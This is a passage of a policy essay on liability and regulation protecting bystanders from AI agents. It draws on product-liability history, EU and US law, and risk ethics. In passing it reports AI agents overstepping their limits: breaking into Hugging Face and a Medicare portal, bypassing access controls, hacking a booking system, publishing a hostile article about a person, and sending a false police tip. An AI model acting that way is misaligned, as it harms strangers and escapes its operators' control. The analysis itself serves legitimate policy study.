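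The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and entered the Medicare portal during internal research. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover such incidents, although the people affected suffer the same harm as they would from a finished product.

However, the exemption does not cover models already on the market or testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks another company's live servers is operating outside the laboratory. But the developer could argue that it never meant to run a real-world test, since the Act defines one as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission and the courts would have to decide whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

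American legislators have mostly avoided this problem by covering internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The July FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model during development, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company uses a model internally. The research exemption is therefore a flaw in the wording of one law, which the EU could amend, rather than a general weakness of harm limits.

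### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Researchers and small companies rely on such models because they can inspect and use them without the developer's permission. A licensing system could make publication impossible if it required developers to prove that no later user could remove the safeguards. Large companies that keep their weights private would then face less competition.

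Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act reply that it would affect few developers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. A laboratory that trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents. It would not need an annual audit or an independent evaluator. The bill lists the release of open weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment, but does not ban it.

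This reply is weaker for the MONITOR Act, because a developer that needs approval could fail to get it. But a published model also can't be recalled, because nobody could switch off the downloaded copies from a central server, just as nobody could with the agent that wrote about Shambaugh. A regulator that wants to protect bystanders from such a model has to act before publication. It could still avoid a general ban by setting a high threshold and approving open models that passed tests with their safeguards removed.

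## Liability to people who never dealt with the product

Most of the harm AI agents have done so far falls below the thresholds in frontier AI law, but the people harmed may still be able to sue. Liability is partly a self-protection tool, because an injured person has to bring the claim, and partly a harm limit, because the threat of paying damages can protect everyone. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, suggests in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general".

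Bystanders benefit only if the law lets them sue a company they never dealt with. For a long time, it mostly did not.

### From the Buick wheel to the bystander

In 1842 an English court rejected a claim by a mail coach driver who was hurt when his coach broke down. The contractor had promised the Postmaster General, not the driver, to keep the coach in good repair. American courts applied the same rule, known as privity, to most manufacturers. Only the direct buyer could sue over a carelessly made product, with exceptions for obvious dangers such as mislabelled poison.

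The New York Court of Appeals broke with this rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the defect with a reasonable inspection. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care if its product would be dangerous when carelessly made, and if it knows that people other than its direct buyer will use the product without testing it again.

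MacPherson was still the car's owner, and he had to prove carelessness. In 1963, California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, which removed the need for that proof. Two years later, an influential summary of American law adopted strict liability for injuries to users and consumers but left open whether it also covered bystanders.

In the California case *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), Sandra Elmore's nearly new car swerved across the road and hit an oncoming vehicle, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose. Claims followed on behalf of people in both cars. The court held that strict liability covered the people in the other car too, and added that "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user". A buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and dealer, but a bystander can't. Most other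 states now also let bystanders claim.

The reasoning fits Rosa well, since she could not inspect Daniel's assistant or choose a more reliable one. But she would have to show that the assistant is a product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), American courts are unsure whether AI models count as products. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) discusses the best-known case, which Megan Garcia brought against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let the case proceed and treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction might help victims of agents, because cancelling an appointment doesn't seem to express an idea. The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January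 2026, before a trial.

The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle to recovery. Product liability law developed around injuries and property damage, and American courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses. In 2015, a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover the lost income by suing for negligence. If an AI agent costs a stranger money without injuring her or damaging her property, she may therefore be unable to recover her losses from anyone.

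### Proving that someone was careless

Without strict liability, a bystander usually has to prove negligence. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard. She must also show that this carelessness caused her loss and that the loss was not too remote from it.

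The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Most thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents, perhaps after some adaptation, but expected claimants to struggle in practice. An agent may depend on a model developer, a toolmaker, the platform it was built on, the company that built it and the business that deployed it. The model developer shapes the agent's basic behaviour but may know little about how customers will use it, while the deployer knows how it is used but is less able to change its behaviour. Even a court with all the facts might not know how to divide the blame, and the claimant may find those facts too expensive or too secret to obtain.

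Contracts between these companies can settle in advance who bears which losses, but third parties generally cannot enforce them. The privity rule, which MacPherson rejected in negligence, therefore still limits what bystanders can gain from contracts.

The working group considered a hypothetical agent that operates a computer for its user, departs from its instructions and causes losses to third parties. If every company had taken sensible precautions and nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, a negligence claim could fail and leave the third parties with the loss. Strict liability would let them recover without first establishing who was at fault, which the companies could argue about among themselves. But the group worried that this liability might have no clear limits, and that some people would take less care if others had to pay. IMDA makes no policy recommendation.

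American courts might partly adopt strict liability on their own. Many states already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where even a careful company must pay for damage to its neighbours. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil discusses extending this doctrine to AI development. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

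In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but extending it in two ways. Victims could recover for economic or emotional injury if a model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. Courts would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law, which lets a claimant use the failure itself as evidence of a defect. In Shambaugh's case, the first change would address the type of harm and the second his lack of access to the agent's records, but he would still need a defendant.

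Lawmakers and courts have begun to reject some defences. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies and individuals from using the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Humanoid Liability notes that the law does not create strict liability. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that in June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but that argument has little force when a summary harms the person it describes, because she cannot make every reader check it.

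### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted limited strict liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software whether it runs on a customer's device or a company's servers, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving carelessness, even if she never bought or used the product.

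She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The factors a court considers include the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal role once she shows that it is likely, unless the company rebuts the presumption.

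These rules answer several of the problems that IMDA's group identified, but they apply only to some kinds of damage. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use professionally, and companies cannot claim under it. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim.

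If Rosa lived in the EU, she could therefore claim for any worsening of her illness caused by the missed appointment, but not for a wasted morning or the leaked record. For the leak, she would have to rely on the separate right to compensation under the GDPR. Hugging Face would get nothing under the directive, and a European in Shambaugh's position would get nothing for damage to his reputation. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, which could protect the makers of software like OpenClaw.

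A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. An AI developer might use this defence after an agent behaved in a way that no available test could have revealed. The European Commission proposed a second law to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Losses the directive doesn't cover therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

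### Strangers and customers in Shavell's model

*Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), an earlier paper by Shavell, shows why the choice between these rules matters more for strangers than for customers. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else. This gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without liability, as long as customers judge the risk correctly. Strangers don't buy the product, so they have no such influence on the seller.

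A negligence rule can make a company take care not to harm strangers, because a careful company owes no damages. But it does not limit how much of a risky activity takes place. Suppose a booking task is worth $2 to the user and costs the company $1 to run, and even with proper care, each task causes an average of $1.50 of harm to strangers. The careful company owes nothing for that harm, so it can sell the task for $1. The user gains $1 and strangers lose $1.50, a net loss to society of 50 cents per task.

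Under strict liability, the company would have to charge at least $2.50 to cover the harm, so the user would decline, which is the better outcome. If the company cut the average harm to 50 cents, it could sell the task for $1.50, and both the user and society would gain.

This argument assumes that victims can do little to prevent the harm. If they could prevent it, full compensation may make them careless, so the law usually reduces or denies damages to people who failed to protect themselves. That matters for a company that leaves its passwords exposed, but hardly for Rosa. The argument also assumes that the developer collects most of the benefits of its product. If an agent helps discover a drug that saves millions of strangers, its developer may earn only a small part of what the discovery is worth, so making the developer pay for every harm could discourage work that is valuable overall.

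Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation give mixed results for AI agents. Companies' better knowledge of their own products favours liability. Administrative costs often do too, because courts handle only the cases in which something went wrong, while a regulator must supervise everyone. The other two factors favour regulation, because some harms from agents could exceed what a company can pay and others are too small to justify a lawsuit.

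### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $500 million a year would cut that risk to 0.2%. Even under strict liability, a court cannot make the developer pay more than it has.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
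| Expected harm to society | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | 0.2% × $100 billion = $200 million | $800 million |
| Expected damages the developer pays | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | 0.2% × $10 billion = $20 million | $80 million |

The precaution would bring society a net gain of $300 million a year, but the developer would lose $420 million by taking it. A negligence rule would help only slightly. If the precaution counted as proper care, a developer that took it would owe nothing for any remaining accident and would save the full $100 million. Under strict liability, the developer would need $62.5 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Investors may value a company at more than that, but much of the value could disappear after a catastrophe, when victims needed it.

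The managers may take the precaution anyway, out of conscience or fear for the company's reputation. The calculation covers only the legal incentive, which is weak.

Compulsory insurance could strengthen the developer's incentive to take the precaution. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion and could verify the precaution, a fair annual premium would fall from $1 billion to $200 million, and the developer would save the full $800 million. If the insurer could not verify the precaution, the premium would stay the same and the incentive would disappear. Insurers would also have to be able to pay. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. Adding that much coverage to the developer's own $10 billion would raise the yearly saving from the precaution to only $208 million.

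Ordinary business insurers are trying to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance may work better for moderate, frequent harms, where insurers can learn from past claims, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Weil's most unusual proposal, according to The Cognitive Revolution, uses punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. After a smaller incident, a court would use them to make the developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked. In the example, the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets by $90 billion, and a 1% annual chance of that excess harm has an expected cost of $900 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also causes nine minor incidents a year, and the precaution would prevent 80% of those as well. With $100 million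 in punitive damages for each incident, the developer would pay $900 million a year without the precaution and $180 million with it. The $720 million saving, added to the original $80 million, equals the precaution's benefit to society.

However, a court setting the amount would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The developer might also learn to prevent the minor incidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. American constitutional law also limits such awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual damages, so an incident that caused $1 million of harm would usually support less than $10 million in punitive damages. In 1993, though, the Court had upheld a $10 million award on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more.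 Weil's proposal would require courts to apply that reasoning to harm that other people might have suffered, but the Court ruled in 2007 that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case.

### When each loss is too small to sue over

Suppose an agent costs a million people $200 each, a total of $200 million that the company could easily pay. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, each victim would lose $4,800 by suing, even if she were certain to win. So nobody sues alone, and the company has no financial reason to prevent another such loss.

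A class action can solve this problem by combining the claims. If one case for all the victims cost $20 million, each person's share would be $20. American class actions for damages normally include everyone affected unless they opt out, so they can protect people who do nothing. They can also deter the company without repaying every victim, as long as the company does not get the unclaimed money back. In a 2019 study of settlements that required people to file a claim, the FTC found a median claim rate of only 9%.

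Bystanders have one advantage over customers. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, and the Supreme Court generally upholds these requirements. Rosa never accepted any such terms, so the company could not easily hold her to them.

The claims in a class action must have enough in common to be decided together. If one update caused all the losses, a court could decide once whether it was defective, but if an agent made many unrelated mistakes, the court might have to examine each one. Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a class of 8,185 people whom the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages in federal court. People whose records an agent read but did not pass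 on might also be unable to claim damages there.

Legislators could instead make individual claims cheaper. IMDA suggests studying simpler dispute procedures, as well as legal presumptions that would leave claimants with less to prove. Fixed damages, like those in Illinois's biometric privacy law, can also make a small claim worth bringing.

A public authority can sue even if no victim does. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state has investigators and lawyers that most bystanders lack. The early warnings in OpenAI's timeline may help to show that the attack was foreseeable, though OpenAI could reply that they look clearer in hindsight.

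A government lawsuit resembles a harm limit because a public institution acts for everyone. But it comes after the harm, and officials can bring only a few cases. In this case, California learned what happened from companies that had disclosed it. The state would find it much harder to sue over a million small losses that nobody had connected to an agent.

### The White House's preference for lawsuits

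The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). President Donald Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

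On 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It issued the warning after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that disobeyed.

Shavell's analysis supports the administration's position in some cases. Liability lets a developer choose its own precautions, and it can cover new kinds of harm before a regulator has written a rule about them. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee, praising the common law's ability to adapt. He thought state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair practices could both apply to AI, but he also urged Congress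 to make AI developers strictly liable.

The administration's approach assumes that someone would be liable under existing law. Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer must be. The main federal hacking law generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if an agent acted on its own. Weil told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc reports, that current law could leave nobody liable for an agent's conduct, even if the same conduct by a person might be criminal. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) treats liability as a promising tool that needs new legislation. Even perfect liability law would give the $10 billion developer too little reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster.

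### Liability bills in Congress

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to close the gap in hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley first described the test for developers as reckless design. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes a lower standard, closer to negligence. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to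 prison.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which currently rules out civil claims for negligently designed software, so a duty on developers to take reasonable precautions would be a substantial change. That duty would fit the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. It would do little for Shambaugh, because publishing a hostile article is not hacking. It might not cover Rosa either, because Daniel's agent had a working login to the booking system, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that misusing information one is entitled to access does not violate the Act.

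Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is broader. Targeted News Service reports that she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm from their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. A bystander would therefore not have to prove carelessness, the hardest part of a negligence claim. The act would also cover the case that troubled Singapore's working group, in which everyone was careful and the agent still did something unexpected.

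Strict liability for developers would not help a bystander who cannot identify the developer. The operator of the agent that wrote about Shambaugh had switched between models from several companies, so Shambaugh might not know which company to sue. Strict liability could also make the wrong party pay. If the clinic gave agents far more access than they needed, it could have prevented the cancellation more cheaply than the model's developer. A developer that had to pay for such mistakes would want the right to recover the money from the deployer or the clinic.

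The SAFE AI Act, also a discussion draft, has a narrower liability clause. Hashim and colleagues report that the clause would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, it would fit the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had asked its agent to research public spending, not to break into anything. It would be a weaker basis for a claim if a user had deliberately told an agent to harm someone. The bill also includes government safety standards and evaluators, which could address catastrophes whose damages developers are unable to pay.

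Older proposals divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A bystander would then have one clear defendant, but could still sue the deployer if the developer had no money. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, foreign developers would also have to name a representative in the United States to receive legal papers.

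Companies may try to pass their liability on to others. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, would make frontier developers strictly liable and void any contract that forced another company to cover damages the developers owe. It would also allow class actions and ban liability waivers and forced arbitration. Victims could sue up to six years after discovering the injury, which matters for people who learn only much later that an agent was involved.

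Other legislators want to limit liability. PYMNTS describes a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish key information about the products' design. A patient harmed by such a product might then have to rely on a claim against her doctor. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some states are considering protection for companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

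Such protection rewards companies for following good practice and makes their costs easier to predict. But Shavell argued that complying with regulation should not automatically end liability, because companies would then have no reason to do more than the rules require. A deployer might know that its agent sometimes cancels strangers' appointments and that a one-line confirmation step would prevent this. If the official guidelines omitted that step, a company with full legal protection could leave it out and owe Rosa nothing.

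## Whether bystanders tip the case towards harm limits

In August 2026 Axios described a real case much like Rosa's. An Australian man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else to make room for him. Presumably nobody asked that person first, and a lost place in a fitness class is hardly worth a lawsuit. If bystanders cannot protect themselves, institutions may have to do it for them. The full argument for this view has five premises:

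1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on people without their consent, except on terms they could reasonably accept.
2. Bystanders to frontier agents have no usable moment of choice.
3. People acting separately cannot prevent much of the harm.
4. Developers and deployers can reduce the harm more cheaply than bystanders can.
5. Nobody can rely on payment afterwards for the largest harms.

If all five are true, preventing those harms must fall mainly to institutions. The argument covers only serious risks. Losing a place in a fitness class may not qualify, but an agent hacking systems to complete an errand probably does.

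### Imposing risk without consent

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defends a state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Yet he rejects a rule that would allow any harm as long as the injurer pays for it. If a man told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month in fear. Other people would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate those who were never injured.

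Nozick also rejects the opposite rule, a ban on all harm the victim has not agreed to. Sometimes a person knows that his activity will hurt somebody but cannot find out whom, so he has nobody to ask. And if the law banned even small risks, it would have to ban trains and mines. But Nozick found no principled point at which a risk becomes too great. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, a small chance of seriously injuring him is hard to dismiss. Society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the actor pays the people he actually harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers. Nozick thought the last option fairer than letting people endanger one another, but the cost of calculating and making those payments would be enormous.

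Giving everyone a veto would be unworkable. If a booking agent could affect a million patients and 99.999% of them accepted the risk, any one of the other ten could still keep it off the market. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, warns that such vetoes would create "a society of stalemates", in which you could stop your neighbour from driving and he could stop you from heating your house with coal.

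The usual alternative is to accept a risk if its total benefits exceed its total harms. Hansson objects that this lets one person's gain justify any danger to another. In his example, a factory can stop a gas leak by sending in a repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying. Or it can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, for about ten expected deaths. Fewer people would be expected to die if the repairman went in, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

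Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. Others may override this right only if the risk belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed to it. Driving can pass this test because people endangered by other drivers may also drive. He added "equitable" to exclude a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be with no society.

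Rosa might have to accept some risk from other people's agents if she could use one herself, or if agents made her clinic cheaper and faster. But a developer could not justify that risk just by showing that its users gain more than she loses. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would judge a model by roughly that comparison. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends identifying who bears a risk, who benefits and who decides. Here, Daniel and the deployer benefit and decide, while Rosa only bears the risk.

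American accident law already makes a similar distinction, according to *The Domain of Torts*. Someone who imposes a one-sided risk for a purely private benefit must pay for the harm, however large the benefit. If the activity benefits the public, courts weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of preventing them. Daniel's Thursday appointment is a private benefit, while a search for new medicines would be a public one.

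With Hansson's revision, the first premise is plausible, but it already gives institutions a large role, because somebody has to decide whether a system of risk-taking is equitable and millions of strangers cannot negotiate that with one another. A reader who thinks such decisions belong to individuals will reject the argument here. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's attempt to derive a state from individual rights fails at every step. But a society without a state would also need some way to decide who may endanger whom, so the problem of risk remains.

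### Whether bystanders could have had a choice

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the second premise, since nobody asked the affected parties in advance. But some of them had no choice only because of how a company had designed or instructed its agent. The deployer could have made Daniel's agent ask Rosa before it touched her booking, and the AI Village organisers could have banned unsolicited emails from the start.

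A law could therefore give some bystanders a choice by requiring agents to ask them before changing their records. This rule would give Rosa a right to consent. It would also work as a harm limit if a public authority tested agents for compliance and took those that failed off the market, because it would then protect her even if she did not know it existed.

Such a rule would not have protected Hugging Face. The agents that broke in were bypassing controls that already denied them access, and agents that do that are unlikely to wait for an answer to a request. The premise is therefore strongest for agents that act outside their instructions or attack systems, and weakest for routine actions on a named person's record.

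### Harm that people cannot prevent separately

Ben could save only 19% of his privacy by refusing to sell his data, because his sister's data revealed the rest. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that such cases are typical of the data economy. Privacy law concentrates on what she calls the vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects her data. But companies collect data largely to learn about other people who resemble her, and Viljoen calls her links to those people horizontal. Even a perfectly informed agreement between a customer and a company leaves those other people out, so Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate.

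Nathalie Smuha, another legal scholar, extends the point from data to AI in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She separates harm to a person, harm to a group and harm to society as a whole. If a biased face recognition system misidentifies a woman, she is harmed as an individual. The group harm is that people who share her skin colour face the same danger, and the societal harm is to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats people equally. A person may not notice the harm to society, or may not mind it, so a law that relies on individual complaints can leave it unaddressed. Smuha draws on environmental law to propose public monitoring, impact assessments open to comment, and a right to go to court without proof of personal injury.

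In *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, Yang and Yan (2026) apply similar reasoning to data protection law. They want it to work like public utility regulation, relying less on individual control and more on accountable institutions. They report that Chinese courts dismissed many data protection claims because the data was not private or because the claimant could not prove fault and causation.

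Hansson points out that some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that receptionists wrongly cancel 1% of appointments and agents raise the figure to 1.5%. At a clinic with 1,000 appointments a year, wrong cancellations rise from 10 to 15, which could easily be chance. None of the 15 patients can tell whether an agent was responsible. An authority that collected figures from 100 such clinics would see a rise from 1,000 to 1,500, which is very unlikely to be chance. Only an institution could discover this harm, and it would need clinics to be required to report their figures.

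Small risks can also add up. If 500 companies each run an agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancelling a given patient's appointment in a year, the patient's total risk is about 0.5%. A regulator that examined the agents one at a time might approve all of them. Nozick saw the same problem with dangerous activities in general and concluded that limiting the total would require a central body to decide which ones to allow.

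The third premise is true of these harms, but not of all harms from agents. A person who blocks an agent's phone calls avoids nearly all of the nuisance, whatever her neighbours do. Self-protection tools can still prevent much of that type of harm.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The fourth premise relies on the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). This is the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. If the law makes that party bear the cost of accidents, the party has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

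Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 clinics admit a booking agent and handle a million appointments a year. The deployer could add a confirmation step for $200,000. Each clinic could spend $500 to restrict what agents may change, for a total of $500,000. Patients could phone the day before to check their bookings, but at $1 of time per call this would cost $1 million a year, and many would learn of the problem too late. The deployer is therefore the cheapest avoider. If only 100 clinics admitted the agent, the clinics would be the cheapest avoiders, because they could fix the problem for $50,000 in total.

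An article in Lawfare generally favours holding the developer responsible, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

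Sometimes the bystander is the cheapest avoider. Hugging Face users could have cancelled their exposed credentials quickly if they had known they were exposed, whereas OpenAI could hardly have found and disabled every password on the internet. But the effort of discovering the exposure also counts. Hugging Face could scan public datasets for credentials automatically, so it may have been a cheaper avoider than either the users or OpenAI.

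Nozick would compensate a victim only for the loss that a reasonably prudent person would have suffered. This limit gives companies a reason to secure their own servers even if a developer has to pay for attacks by its agents. It would not reduce Rosa's compensation, because prudent patients do not phone every day to check that their appointments still exist.

The party that takes the precaution also doesn't have to be the one that pays for it. Nozick gives the example of houses near an airport. Soundproofing a house may be cheaper than making every aircraft quieter, but he suggests that the airlines or the airport should pay for it, because they and their passengers benefit from the flights. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could pay for security improvements at companies its agents might attack. A law that only required those companies to protect themselves would leave them with a cost OpenAI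 had created.

A regulator or court may not know who the cheapest avoider is. *The Economics of Strict Liability* describes the economist Mario Rizzo's objection that the concept is too elusive for courts to apply, because technology changes and nobody can measure social costs objectively. He prefers strict liability, which doesn't require courts to identify the cheapest avoider. Calabresi and Melamed instead argue that if the cheapest avoider is unknown, the law should place the cost on whoever can most easily find that party and pay it to act. A developer already has contracts with its deployers, and deployers can negotiate with clinics. Rosa cannot negotiate with any of them about a risk she has never heard of. The premise can therefore guide the law even where nobody has accurate figures.

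### Whether money can repair the largest harms

The four premises so far could support strict liability just as well as regulation, because having to pay for the harm would push whoever can prevent it most cheaply to do so. The case for regulation therefore depends heavily on the claim that payment is unreliable. A developer with $10 billion cannot pay for a $100 billion disaster, and no payment can compensate people who die.

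Nozick asked how people can be free to impose risks whose costs they could not cover, but he also saw that banning every uninsured risk would restrict many people who would never hurt anyone. He suggested that society should compensate people for some bans. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it takes away an ordinary part of his life and owes him something, such as money for taxis. It owes nothing to a manufacturer that has to give up an unusually dangerous process but has other ways to make a profit. A frontier developer that has to withhold one model is much more like the manufacturer.

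A compensation fund could answer part of the fifth premise. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses no-fault schemes that would pay victims of AI agents quickly, without determining who was to blame. The United States has run such a scheme for vaccine injuries since 1988. It has awarded more than $5 billion, funded by a vaccine tax of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

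A similar fund for agents would help Rosa, and it could still pay if a developer went bankrupt. But a flat tax gives a company no reason to make its product safer, since careful and careless companies pay the same. Vaccines have a separate safeguard, because manufacturers need FDA approval before they can sell them. A fund of a few billion dollars would be far too small for the largest disasters. The premise therefore holds for catastrophes, but for moderate harms a fund could work well alongside rules that make agents safer.

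### Thierer's case for individual choice

The policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes broad new rules. In *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing*, he argues that people value privacy too differently for one legal standard to suit them all, and that any standard would be increasingly hard to enforce online. He recommends a "3-E" approach of education, empowerment and selective enforcement of existing laws, such as fraud, contract and tort law. His model is children's online safety, where parents can use filters and teach their children what to avoid. People who care unusually strongly about privacy would have to find their own ways to protect it.

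Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* applies this outlook to new technology in general. He argues that people should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He warns that government rules based on worst-case scenarios may prevent the best outcomes.

His approach suits Daniel, who can learn what his assistant does, change its settings or stop using it. It helps Rosa much less, because no education campaign could have told her that Daniel's agent was about to take her appointment, and she had no setting to change. She is left with the enforcement of existing law, which often gives bystanders no practical claim. People also disagree far less about whether strangers may cancel their medical appointments than about targeted advertising.

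Thierer's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer, because they apply to harm limits too. A regulator could not easily have stopped the agent that attacked Shambaugh, because it ran on somebody's private computer. Thierer accepts restrictions where there is a compelling case of serious harm, so his disagreement with the five-premise argument is largely about the burden of proof. His default would require a regulator to show that a model was dangerous, whereas licensing would require the developer to show that it was safe. If evidence of danger is likely to arrive only after a disaster, his default leaves bystanders unprotected until then.

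### What risk regulation leaves out

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that individuals cannot prevent the harm, not that institutions can. After the first 737 MAX crash, for example, the aviation regulator had an estimate of the danger and the legal power to ground the plane, but let it keep flying.

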